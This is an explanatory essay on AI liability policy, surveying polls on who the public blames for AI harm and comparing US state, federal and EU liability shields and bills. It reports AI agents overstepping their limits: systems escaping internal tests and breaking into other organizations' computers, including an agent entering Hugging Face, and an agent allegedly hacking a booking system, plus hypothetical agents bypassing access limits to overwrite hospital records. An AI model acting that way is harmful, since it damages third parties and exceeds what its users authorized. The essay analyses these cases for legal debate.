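The company has asked Congress for the protection it won in Nevada to apply nationwide. *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short 2026) describes its lobbying to include that protection in the federal transportation bill, the kind of law that raised Amtrak's liability cap in 2015. In May 2026 a House committee adopted an amendment by Vince Fong, a California Republican, that would override state laws making ride-hailing companies liable for harm done by their drivers, except in cases of gross negligence or crime. Fong presented it as a way to lower fares, according to a *Sacramento Bee* report on Consumer Watchdog's site. The Democratic Women's Caucus (2026) asked the Speaker to remove it because it would shield companies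 from lawsuits by passengers who allege sexual assault. In July, 21 members led by Derek Tran, a Democrat, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, made the same request (Semafor's *Lawmakers want rideshare liability shield dropped* (2026)).

Neither the fare argument nor the assault argument has yet been tested in a vote of the full House. In September, Congress postponed the transportation bill and extended existing funding until December 11 (Kimble, 2026). The committee's chairman, Sam Graves, said he still intended to pass the bill, according to the AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding*.

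## Whom the public sides with when AI causes harm

Campaigns to limit lawsuits have done best when they had a sympathetic defendant or obvious savings to point to, and AI developers so far have neither. When pollsters describe a harm and ask who should be responsible, most people name a company. But pollsters have rarely asked what people would give up to keep the right to sue, and they have asked much more about people harmed by AI than about people whose own AI agent harms someone else.

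### Polls that ask about liability

In September 2025, the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 American adults to choose between two statements, which appear in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. Under the first, people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI systems should be able to hold developers or deployers liable for damages. Under the second, Congress should shield AI companies from liability for harm they did not intend, such as when an AI service helps someone make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Respondents chose the first by 59 percent to 20, with 21 percent unsure, and registered voters chose it by 62 to 20.

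The second statement was unnecessarily hard to agree with because it mentioned weapons, while the first mentioned only bad recommendations. Neither statement described a limit on damages. A company that can owe at most $10 million is still liable for damages, so a person could pick the first statement and also support a limit.

Other advocacy groups have found larger majorities with blunter questions. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, an older poll, found that 73 percent of voters supported holding AI companies liable. In Illinois, where legislators were considering a liability shield, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told WIRED that 90 percent of the people his group polled opposed exempting AI companies, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The word "exempt" suggests full immunity, but the Illinois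 bill attached conditions such as publishing safety reports, and a question that mentioned them would probably have drawn less opposition.

A British poll provides a useful check because its questions did not come from an advocacy group. In August 2026, after AI systems had escaped internal tests and entered other organizations' computers, YouGov asked the public who bore the most responsibility. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14 percent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government and 7 percent the company whose computers were breached. Respondents could support several remedies, and 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI caused, while only 24 percent favored industry self-regulation.

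### When pollsters offer the user as an answer

The British incidents had no outside user to blame, but polls about chatbots and shopping agents cover cases that do, and the answers change somewhat. An earlier YouGov survey asked more than 18,000 people in 17 countries and territories who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives wrong information. Riskified, which sells fraud protection to online shops, asked 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who should be responsible for unauthorized or mistaken purchases by AI, as reported in Russell's *Survey*. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by YouGov and Visa, the 42 percent who said they were likely to let AI shop for them ranked the parties responsible for fixing an unwanted purchase.

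| Poll | What went wrong | Blamed a company | Blamed the customer or user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 17 markets | A company's chatbot gave wrong information | 80% (company using it 54%, its developer 26%) | 3% |
| Russell, US and Britain | An AI made a wrong or unauthorized purchase | 74% (AI platform 51%, retailer 23%) | 19% |
| YouGov, likely US adopters | A shopping agent bought something unwanted | 55% (AI service 33%, developer 22%) | 28% |

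The user's share is higher when the user has given the AI a job. This fits the experiments on stolen money, in which people cared a lot about what the user had asked for. The three polls differ in wording and sample, though, so the increase could have other causes.

Likely adopters also disagree, with 28 percent ranking the user first and 36 percent ranking the user last. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that consumers expected the AI platform to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase and were not confident that anyone would protect them.

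In both shopping polls the user is also the victim, so accepting responsibility means putting up with an unwanted pair of shoes rather than paying a stranger. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case closer to the café owner's. An Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. None of these polls asked about one customer's agent harming another customer.

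### More use, less trust

Americans are adopting AI quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that about one in four used them daily. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 51 percent had used AI to research a topic, up from 37 percent a year earlier.

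Americans have not become more comfortable with AI as adoption has grown. In the Quinnipiac poll, the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21 percent, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year. By September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026).

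No repeated poll question has tracked whether support for lawsuits is also rising. The experiment by Hou and colleagues gives a reason not to assume it is, since articles about AI's dangers barely changed whom their readers blamed.

The liability polls also don't show how Democrats and Republicans differ, so the best substitute is opinion on regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans. The gap is sizable, but majorities of both parties held this view.

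Republicans have become more confident than Democrats that AI would act in the public interest. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Republicans who were confident rose from 45 percent in late 2024 to 56 percent in August 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 56 to 44 percent. Even so, 57 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats wanted AI strictly regulated. Gallup found that Republicans trusted businesses with AI more than other groups did, but their trust had dropped the most over the year, from 41 to 35 percent.

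Age made little difference to blame in Britain, where 55 to 58 percent of every age group blamed the AI company. Young Americans' views of AI have worsened faster than those of older Americans, however. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in one year. This age group is also among the most likely to use AI, which weakens the theory that familiarity will win people over.

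### Do heavy users side with developers?

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in late May, asked whose judgment on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Adults overall chose their member of Congress by 34 percent to 26 percent, with 40 percent unsure. But the 18 percent who used AI several times a day chose the chief executive by 44 percent to 34 percent.

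That group has only about 270 people, so a ten-point lead could be chance, but the 18-point difference from the public as a whole is too large to dismiss. The network released the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. A bigger limitation is that people can trust a company's boss more than Congress on how to write rules without wanting the company protected when it hurts someone.

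Among heavy users of AI, 44 percent favor the chief executive, and the figures imply that about 22 percent of everyone else do. If heavy use spread to half of all adults and the new heavy users adopted the views of the present ones, support for chief executives would be about 33 percent, roughly level with Congress. That is likely an overestimate, because people who already liked AI were probably the first to use it all day.

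The Annenberg survey suggests that heavy users view AI more favorably than other people do but are not much more supportive of light regulation. It defined heavy use more loosely, and the group included about a third of adults. Among these users, 29 percent said AI would be good for the country and 29 percent said it would be bad. Among non-users, 9 percent said good and 54 percent said bad. Yet 63 percent of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70 percent of light users and 71 percent of non-users. Given the size of the groups, these differences on regulation could be mostly sampling error.

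Frequent use can also make people feel better informed than they are. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users correctly judged only 49 percent of a set of statements about it, compared with 48 percent for the public as a whole. Forty-eight percent of daily users also described themselves as worried about AI.

### Who could come to identify with a developer

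A March Quinnipiac poll came closest to measuring whether the public identifies with AI developers. It asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Five percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent didn't know enough to say. Republicans were no likelier than Democrats to say yes, though many more Republicans were unsure. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 9 percent felt represented and 64 percent did not. As undecided people learn about AI, most seem to conclude that its developers don't represent them.

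The university's second poll of the year, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that by September 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Pilots in 1994 wanted Cessna to survive because they loved its planes and needed its parts. To win that kind of support, AI companies would need a similar bond with their customers or a larger cause that people associate with them.

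Competition with China is the most obvious cause, and companies and politicians have often invoked it, but it hasn't caught on with the public so far. When Annenberg asked in February and March what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", 5 percent expected a positive one and 43 percent a negative one. Some respondents may have thought the question was whether AI would worsen relations between the two countries, so the 5 percent could understate national pride in American AI.

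Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a more direct test, a July 2024 poll in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over a race for extremely powerful AI. The careful option also included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which gave respondents another reason to choose it. On Quinnipiac's plainer September question, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development.

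Concern about jobs helped the small-plane law pass a Democratic Congress, but it works against AI companies. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans said AI would probably reduce job opportunities, and 7 percent expected an increase. AI developers would struggle to find an advocate like the machinists' representative who argued forcefully for the aircraft factories, except perhaps among people who build data centers.

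Attachment to the product is harder to judge. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes a commercial report in which 74 percent trusted a personal agent more than their best friend. When the Morning Consult poll asked people to choose between AI and close friends and family, 16 percent trusted AI more and 61 percent trusted friends and family more. The two results can't both describe ordinary adults, and Morning Consult's sample was weighted to match the country.

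The best argument that developers could still gain sympathy rests on the benefits AI might bring. Annenberg found in the spring that 57 percent expected AI to help medical research, as did 72 percent of heavy users. When JUST Capital had people rank their priorities, they put advances in health, education and engineering above worries about jobs and the environment. A campaign fronted by patients could argue that lawsuits would delay cures. It could work even if people disliked AI companies, just as Amtrak's liability cap did not depend on affection for railroads. But the top three priorities in the JUST Capital ranking all concerned safety and human control.

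Specific benefits can also change minds. In the Morning Consult poll, people opposed a local data center by 47 percent to 34. After hearing about a package that included 500 jobs, school funding and lower electric bills, they supported it by 50 to 24. No single benefit was enough on its own. Respondents took the package on trust, whereas real voters would hear opponents question it. Still, this is the closest parallel in the AI polls to the bargain that won over pilots.

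The richest households already lean toward the industry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52 percent of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do them more good than harm in daily life, compared with 26 percent in households earning under $50,000. If Gilens and Page are right that affluent citizens have more influence on policy, opinion could shift among the people who most influence legislators before it shifts nationally.

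AI developers might also benefit from shifting attention to the people who misuse their systems. Gun makers and internet companies won their liability shields partly by arguing that responsibility lay with the person who fired the gun or wrote the post. The public may be open to the same argument from AI companies. In September, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so.

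### How much the polls can predict

Poll results often favor the sponsor's business. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), a survey for the marketing agency Croud found that 69 percent of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual purchase. The fraud-protection company Riskified found that 55 percent were uncomfortable with AI agents buying things for them. Both companies may have reported their results accurately, but letting an agent reorder dish soap is different from handing it a credit card, and each company asked about the version that suited its business.

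Each side can also cite a poll in its favor on federal preemption, which could decide whether injured people can sue under state law. Public Citizen's compilation includes a May 2025 poll in which voters trusted states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. When Annenberg asked who should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent chose the states. People may trust their governor more than Congress and still think a national industry needs national rules.

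The lack of a price in the liability questions is a more serious problem for forecasting a vote. Most people agree when pollsters ask them to accept slower AI development in return for oversight, but the liability questions mentioned no subscription fee, insurance premium, or service that a company might withdraw. New Yorkers who supported limits on car-crash lawsuits this year expected to save perhaps $190 each. Nobody knows how much AI customers would want to save before they accepted limits on AI lawsuits.

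Most people also haven't thought much about the issue. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the center's spring survey, 24 percent said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, the highest share for any of the eight policy areas tested. Voters do not yet get a strong signal from their party on the issue, so a well-funded campaign could still shape how many of them see it.

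Public Citizen also cites a January 2024 poll in which 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who favored regulating AI. Voters can sincerely hold that preference and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Supporters of AI lawsuits would start with a large majority, but California's 2014 malpractice vote suggests that a sympathetic victim may not be enough against a well-funded campaign about costs.

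### When people own agents that act for them

So far people mostly fear that an agent will lose their money. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults for SEON, another fraud-prevention company. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had requested, and the share ranged from 34 percent of millennials to 65 percent of baby boomers. In the Visa survey, 81 percent of likely adopters would not let an agent spend more than $100 without permission. SEON also found that 68 percent use an agent every week for a personal task, which is hard to believe because Pew found in February that only about half of adults ever used chatbots. Some SEON respondents probably counted any AI program as an agent.

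Fear of being sued is less common, but one in seven Britons worries that an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, according to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*. If agents become as common as cars, more people will know someone whose agent sent a defamatory message or broke into a booking system, and they may start to see AI lawsuits from the defendant's side. This is an inference from the history of other industries, and none of these surveys tested whether fear of being sued changes opinions on liability limits.

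The fear could also turn owners against developers. Owners might want the company that built the agent to pay for everything, as the British self-driving law makes the car's insurer pay while protecting the person in the seat from prosecution. The poll of likely adopters is consistent with this, as 55 percent put one of the AI companies first in responsibility for fixing an unwanted purchase. Owners would have reason to join developers only if a single law protected both, or if lawsuits against developers made agents noticeably more expensive.

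Car owners' behavior suggests that the price of insurance would matter more to owners of AI agents than fear of liability. Drivers bought insurance and complained about the premiums instead of organizing to cap what a careless driver could owe. Agent owners might do the same if home or business insurers covered agent damage cheaply, and legislators would then face pressure when premiums jumped. If insurers refused to cover it at all, a small-business owner whose bookkeeping agent went rogue would be a much more sympathetic advocate for a liability cap than any AI company.

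## The AI liability limits now proposed or in force

Ordinary state injury law still governs most of the harm that AI systems cause in the United States. A bill in Illinois and another in Congress would take away some claims against AI developers, while a larger group of newer bills would make developers easier to sue. Under the first two bills, a protected developer would owe nothing and victims would have to collect from someone else, whereas under the Amtrak ceiling, injured passengers share a fixed sum.

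### Illinois and the hundredth victim

Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would limit the liability of companies that build "frontier" models, the most powerful AI systems. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on its risk assessments. Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026) explains that a critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if the model had helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon.

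Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer that carelessly skipped an important safety test, and so never learned of the danger, would usually be negligent but not reckless. Its victims could sue after a small accident but not after a disaster.

If a careless developer's model seriously injured people whose losses averaged $2 million each, the developer could owe $198 million for 99 victims but would owe nothing for 100. The victims could still sue the business that deployed the model or the person who used it, but the bill has no compensation fund for them, unlike the federal laws on nuclear accidents and vaccines.

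Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test their models. The shield would end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Munis points out that the bill provides no way to enforce the published safety plans.

OpenAI supported the bill, and its spokesperson told WIRED that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still be liable for anything below the thresholds, but two law professors who spoke to Munis were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that for highly dangerous activities,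 the defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

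SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. On May 22 the Illinois Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, which usually means a bill has missed a deadline, and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which relies on audits of frontier developers.

By June, OpenAI may have been backing away from its position. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented that month on a blueprint for federal rules, apparently OpenAI's, that endorsed liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The institute complained that the blueprint stated this only as a principle and gave no standard that a court could apply. The word "blanket" also leaves room for a conditional shield like the one in SB 3444.

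### Similar numbers with different purposes

In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds resemble the ones in SB 3444, but they don't affect what victims can collect.

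| Text | Threshold | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A developer that was merely careless owes nothing, if it published its reports |
| SB 3261 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | The event counts as a "catastrophic risk" for incident reporting |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The government may block the model |

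AI safety advocates criticized the draft's effect on regulators' powers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes within days.

### A shield that would leave doctors to pay

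Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the proposed federal shield, the RISE Act, in June 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how a model was trained. The bill would protect a developer whose tool makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client, unless the developer acted recklessly or fraudulently. The professional would still owe the client the usual duty of care.

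The case for this shield is that a professional is trained to check the tool's work, usually carries insurance and can decline to use it. That argument is reasonable for a tool whose mistakes are visible, such as a program that drafts legal briefs, but weaker for a program that reads scans better than most of the doctors using it, since those doctors may have no way to spot its mistakes.

The shield could also reduce what an injured patient collects, because the whole claim would fall on a defendant whose damages may already be capped. Suppose a faulty diagnostic tool costs a California patient $1 million in wages and care, and a jury values the patient's pain at $2 million. The patient could collect the full $3 million if allowed to sue the developer. In a suit against only the doctor, the state's 2026 malpractice cap of $470,000 on pain and suffering would reduce the total to $1.47 million.

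Doctors have been the most effective public face for limits on lawsuits, but the RISE Act would put their interests in conflict with those of AI developers. In the 2021 survey on medical AI, physicians were more willing than the public to hold the software vendor liable.

### The AI LEAD Act, clause by clause

The most detailed bill on the other side is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in 2025. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group better known for supporting tort reform. The bill would create a federal right to sue, and a victim could win by proving any one of four things:

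- the developer designed the system carelessly
- the developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to an explicit promise
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken every possible care

To win a claim over a bad design, the victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. That is difficult with a model whose own builders often can't explain why it did something. The bill eases the problem by letting a court infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

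Following the rules would protect a developer less than it would under SB 3444. A product that broke a safety regulation would automatically count as defective for the risk the regulation addressed. A product that complied could still be defective, although the court could consider its compliance.

The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, which would help victims like the coffee wholesaler, whose losses may be mostly financial. But the wholesaler may not be able to sue under the bill. Although section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer" and the definition of a claimant includes corporations, the clause on who may file suit lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Unless the sponsors change that clause, an incorporated wholesaler might have to persuade an attorney general to sue, or rely on state law.

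Businesses that use AI would get more protection than developers. A business that licensed a system and used it as intended would not be liable simply for doing so. It would become liable like a developer if it deliberately misused the system or changed the system's purpose or function in a way the developer had not authorized or expected. If the business did neither, and the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the business from the case. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the business could have to pay in its place and then seek reimbursement.

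The bill is unclear about what happens when both are at fault. Each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. The phrase combines two opposite rules, so in the earlier example of the bankrupt startup and the rich company, the victim could collect either $10 million or $1 million, depending on which rule applies.

The bill would also ban contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep or pass stronger protections. The bill sets no ceiling on damages and requires no insurance. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Insurers would have reason to object, because they set the premiums for those earlier years under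 the old law.

### Bills that followed the break-ins

Newer proposals focus on AI agents that harm outsiders, as the OpenAI and Anthropic models did in the summer of 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that on October 1 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, presented a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The bill's supporters argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

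But an ordinary user could count as an operator. The café owner's agent got around a block on the wholesaler's site, which is close to what the senators want to punish. Whether the owner could be punished depends on what an operator must know or intend. The existing federal anti-hacking law requires intentional access, and the owner meant only to collect invoices.

A week later Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

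The SAFE AI Act goes further by combining liability with regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released its text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it stronger than Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. They report that it would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". Government evaluators would also work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block unsafe models. Most of the bill's measures would start after 18 months.

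The sponsors have said little about that liability clause. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), published in November, promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but did not mention lawsuits by victims. Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would punish a developer without compensating victims.

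The Trump administration's preference for liability over new safety rules has also made it harder to argue for a broad liability shield. Eastland names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, as supporters of that approach. On October 9 the president's AI task force told companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. If Republicans oppose safety rules because companies already face lawsuits, they can't easily support blocking those lawsuits. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for that approach to work.

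### Strict liability for the largest disasters

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, published model bills for state legislatures in July. One would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. SB 3444 also singles out the biggest disasters, but it would give special protection to developers instead of victims.

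The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses that have little ability to test the models. According to its one-page summary (2026), the institute's bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses and would ban forced arbitration and liability waivers. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury and could still bring the existing kinds of claim.

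A second model bill, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), would instead bring frontier models under ordinary product liability law. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also authorize joint and several liability among the companies in the "value chain". That would help victims collect, but it could make the café's bookkeeping service pay the AI company's share of the damages.

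Courts could also impose strict liability without a new law. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs with activities such as blasting, where strict liability already applies. Its main evidence is that nobody can fully remove the risk to computer systems. OpenAI did not realize for nearly a week that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

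Courts deciding whether an activity is ultrahazardous usually consider whether it remains seriously dangerous despite reasonable care and whether it is common. About half of American adults use chatbots, so a defendant could argue that AI is as ordinary as driving. A plaintiff could answer that the relevant activity is building frontier models, which only a handful of companies do.

### Which state lawsuits Congress might override

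A federal law that overrode state injury claims could limit liability more than any of these shields, but most of the recent proposals would override only laws written specifically for AI. The best known is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Hujber, who summarized the draft for the innovation policy group SSTI, writes that it would not affect common law remedies, laws that apply to everyone, or laws on how people use AI.

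Under that draft, a victim could therefore still sue for negligence or over a defective product. A state that adopted the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill might have more trouble, because a developer could argue that a law aimed only at frontier developers regulates how they build models.

Two Senate drafts pair federal preemption with new duties for AI companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also override certain state AI laws but allow stronger ones, and would repeal Section 230, which shields internet companies, after two years, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026,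 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

By December the bargain had moved in the states' favor. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI, FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would all leave stronger state laws in place, which they call a remarkable shift. None has passed, and any that don't pass by January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Laws that divide the bill

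Some laws already in force, or about to be, affect who pays for AI harm without giving anyone immunity. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it leaves other defenses available. A business sued over AI it used could still argue that the damage was unforeseeable or that the developer was more to blame.

Colorado's 2026 law covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. When such a decision is illegally discriminatory, the law divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did. A developer would be at fault for selling a biased hiring tool, and an employer would be at fault for using the tool in a way the developer had warned against.

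The European Union's revised directive on defective products no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such caps if they were at least 70 million euros, and Germany set its cap at 85 million. Under Germany's cap, 400 people who suffered 200 million euros of harm from one defect could collect 42.5 cents for each euro they had lost. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and it covers software, including AI systems. It also lets a court presume a defect when the case is too technical for the victim to prove one without excessive difficulty.

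European companies have lost a liability ceiling, and American developers currently have none. But the directive covers a narrower range of harm than the AI LEAD Act would. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged belongings or lost personal data, excluding data they use for work.

### One damaged set of hospital records

Suppose a medical billing company tells its AI agent to check the status of unpaid bills on a hospital's website. The agent gets around an access limit and overwrites patient records. Restoring them and postponing operations costs the hospital $6 million. A jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the model's developer, 40 percent on the billing company and 10 percent on the hospital, which had poor backups. The billing company can pay only $1 million.

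SB 3444 would not affect this case, because the loss is far below $1 billion. Ordinary Illinois law would apply, and it generally lets a victim collect the whole award from any defendant at least 25 percent at fault. If the court counts corrupted records as damaged property, the hospital would collect $5.4 million, its full loss minus its own share.

The SAFE AI Act draft seems to fit the case well, since the hospital is a third party and nobody told the agent to break in. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the hospital would have to prove carelessness, or whose intentions determine whether an action was unintended. If a clerk at the billing company had told the agent to get past the limit "however you can", the developer would argue that its customer wanted the break-in.

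Colorado's 2026 law would not cover the hospital's claim, because the agent made no decision about a person. But the state's ordinary fault rule would divide liability similarly, since it generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. The developer would owe $3 million, and the billing company would pay $1 million of the $2.4 million it owed.

| Text | Does it reach the hospital's $6 million loss? | What the hospital collects |
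| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 3444 | No, so ordinary Illinois law applies | $5.4 million |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably | $5.4 million, if its own fault still counts against it |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No, so ordinary Colorado law applies | $4.0 million |
| Revised EU directive | No, because a hospital is not a human being | Nothing under the directive |

SB 3444 would matter if the damage spread to patients. If the corrupted records led to wrong doses that seriously injured 120 people, and their losses averaged $2 million each, the total would be $240 million. According to BillTrack50, critical harms include those a model causes by acting without human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Breaking into a hospital's computers would probably qualify. If it did, a developer that had been careless but not reckless, and had published its reports, would owe the patients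 nothing.

The billing company's $1 million would be about $8,300 per patient, so the patients' lawyers would turn to the hospital. The hospital, itself harmed by the agent, would become the main defendant, even though the jury in the smaller case put five times as much fault on the developer.

### Insurers, small firms and open models

Supporters of limits argue that insurers won't cover losses they can't estimate. The worry is reasonable, because one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day. If a faulty update damages 2,000 businesses that each have $1 million of cover, insurers could owe $2 billion. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, for use from January 2026.

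A liability shield for developers would make this problem worse for the insurers of other businesses. After paying a claim, an insurer can normally try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but under SB 3444 it could not recover it from the developer after a disaster. The developer's own insurer doesn't need a legal limit on liability, because its policy already limits what it must pay.

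A liability ceiling protects a developer's assets from claims above it. Companies that made equipment for nuclear reactors worried about such claims in 1957, and the same worry could affect whether investors will fund an AI company. But a ceiling can be a very expensive way to ease that worry. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A $500 million ceiling would reduce the developer's expected payments to $500,000 a year and leave the other $9.5 million with victims, their insurers and public programs. Congress could instead require developers to carry $500 million of insurance and leave them liable for any harm above that amount.

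Defending a lawsuit can ruin a small firm even if it wins. Spending what the aircraft maker Beech did to defend each crash case would put many startups out of business. The AI LEAD Act would apply to anyone who designs or substantially modifies an AI system, so a two-person company that adapted a larger firm's model could face the same strict liability as that firm.

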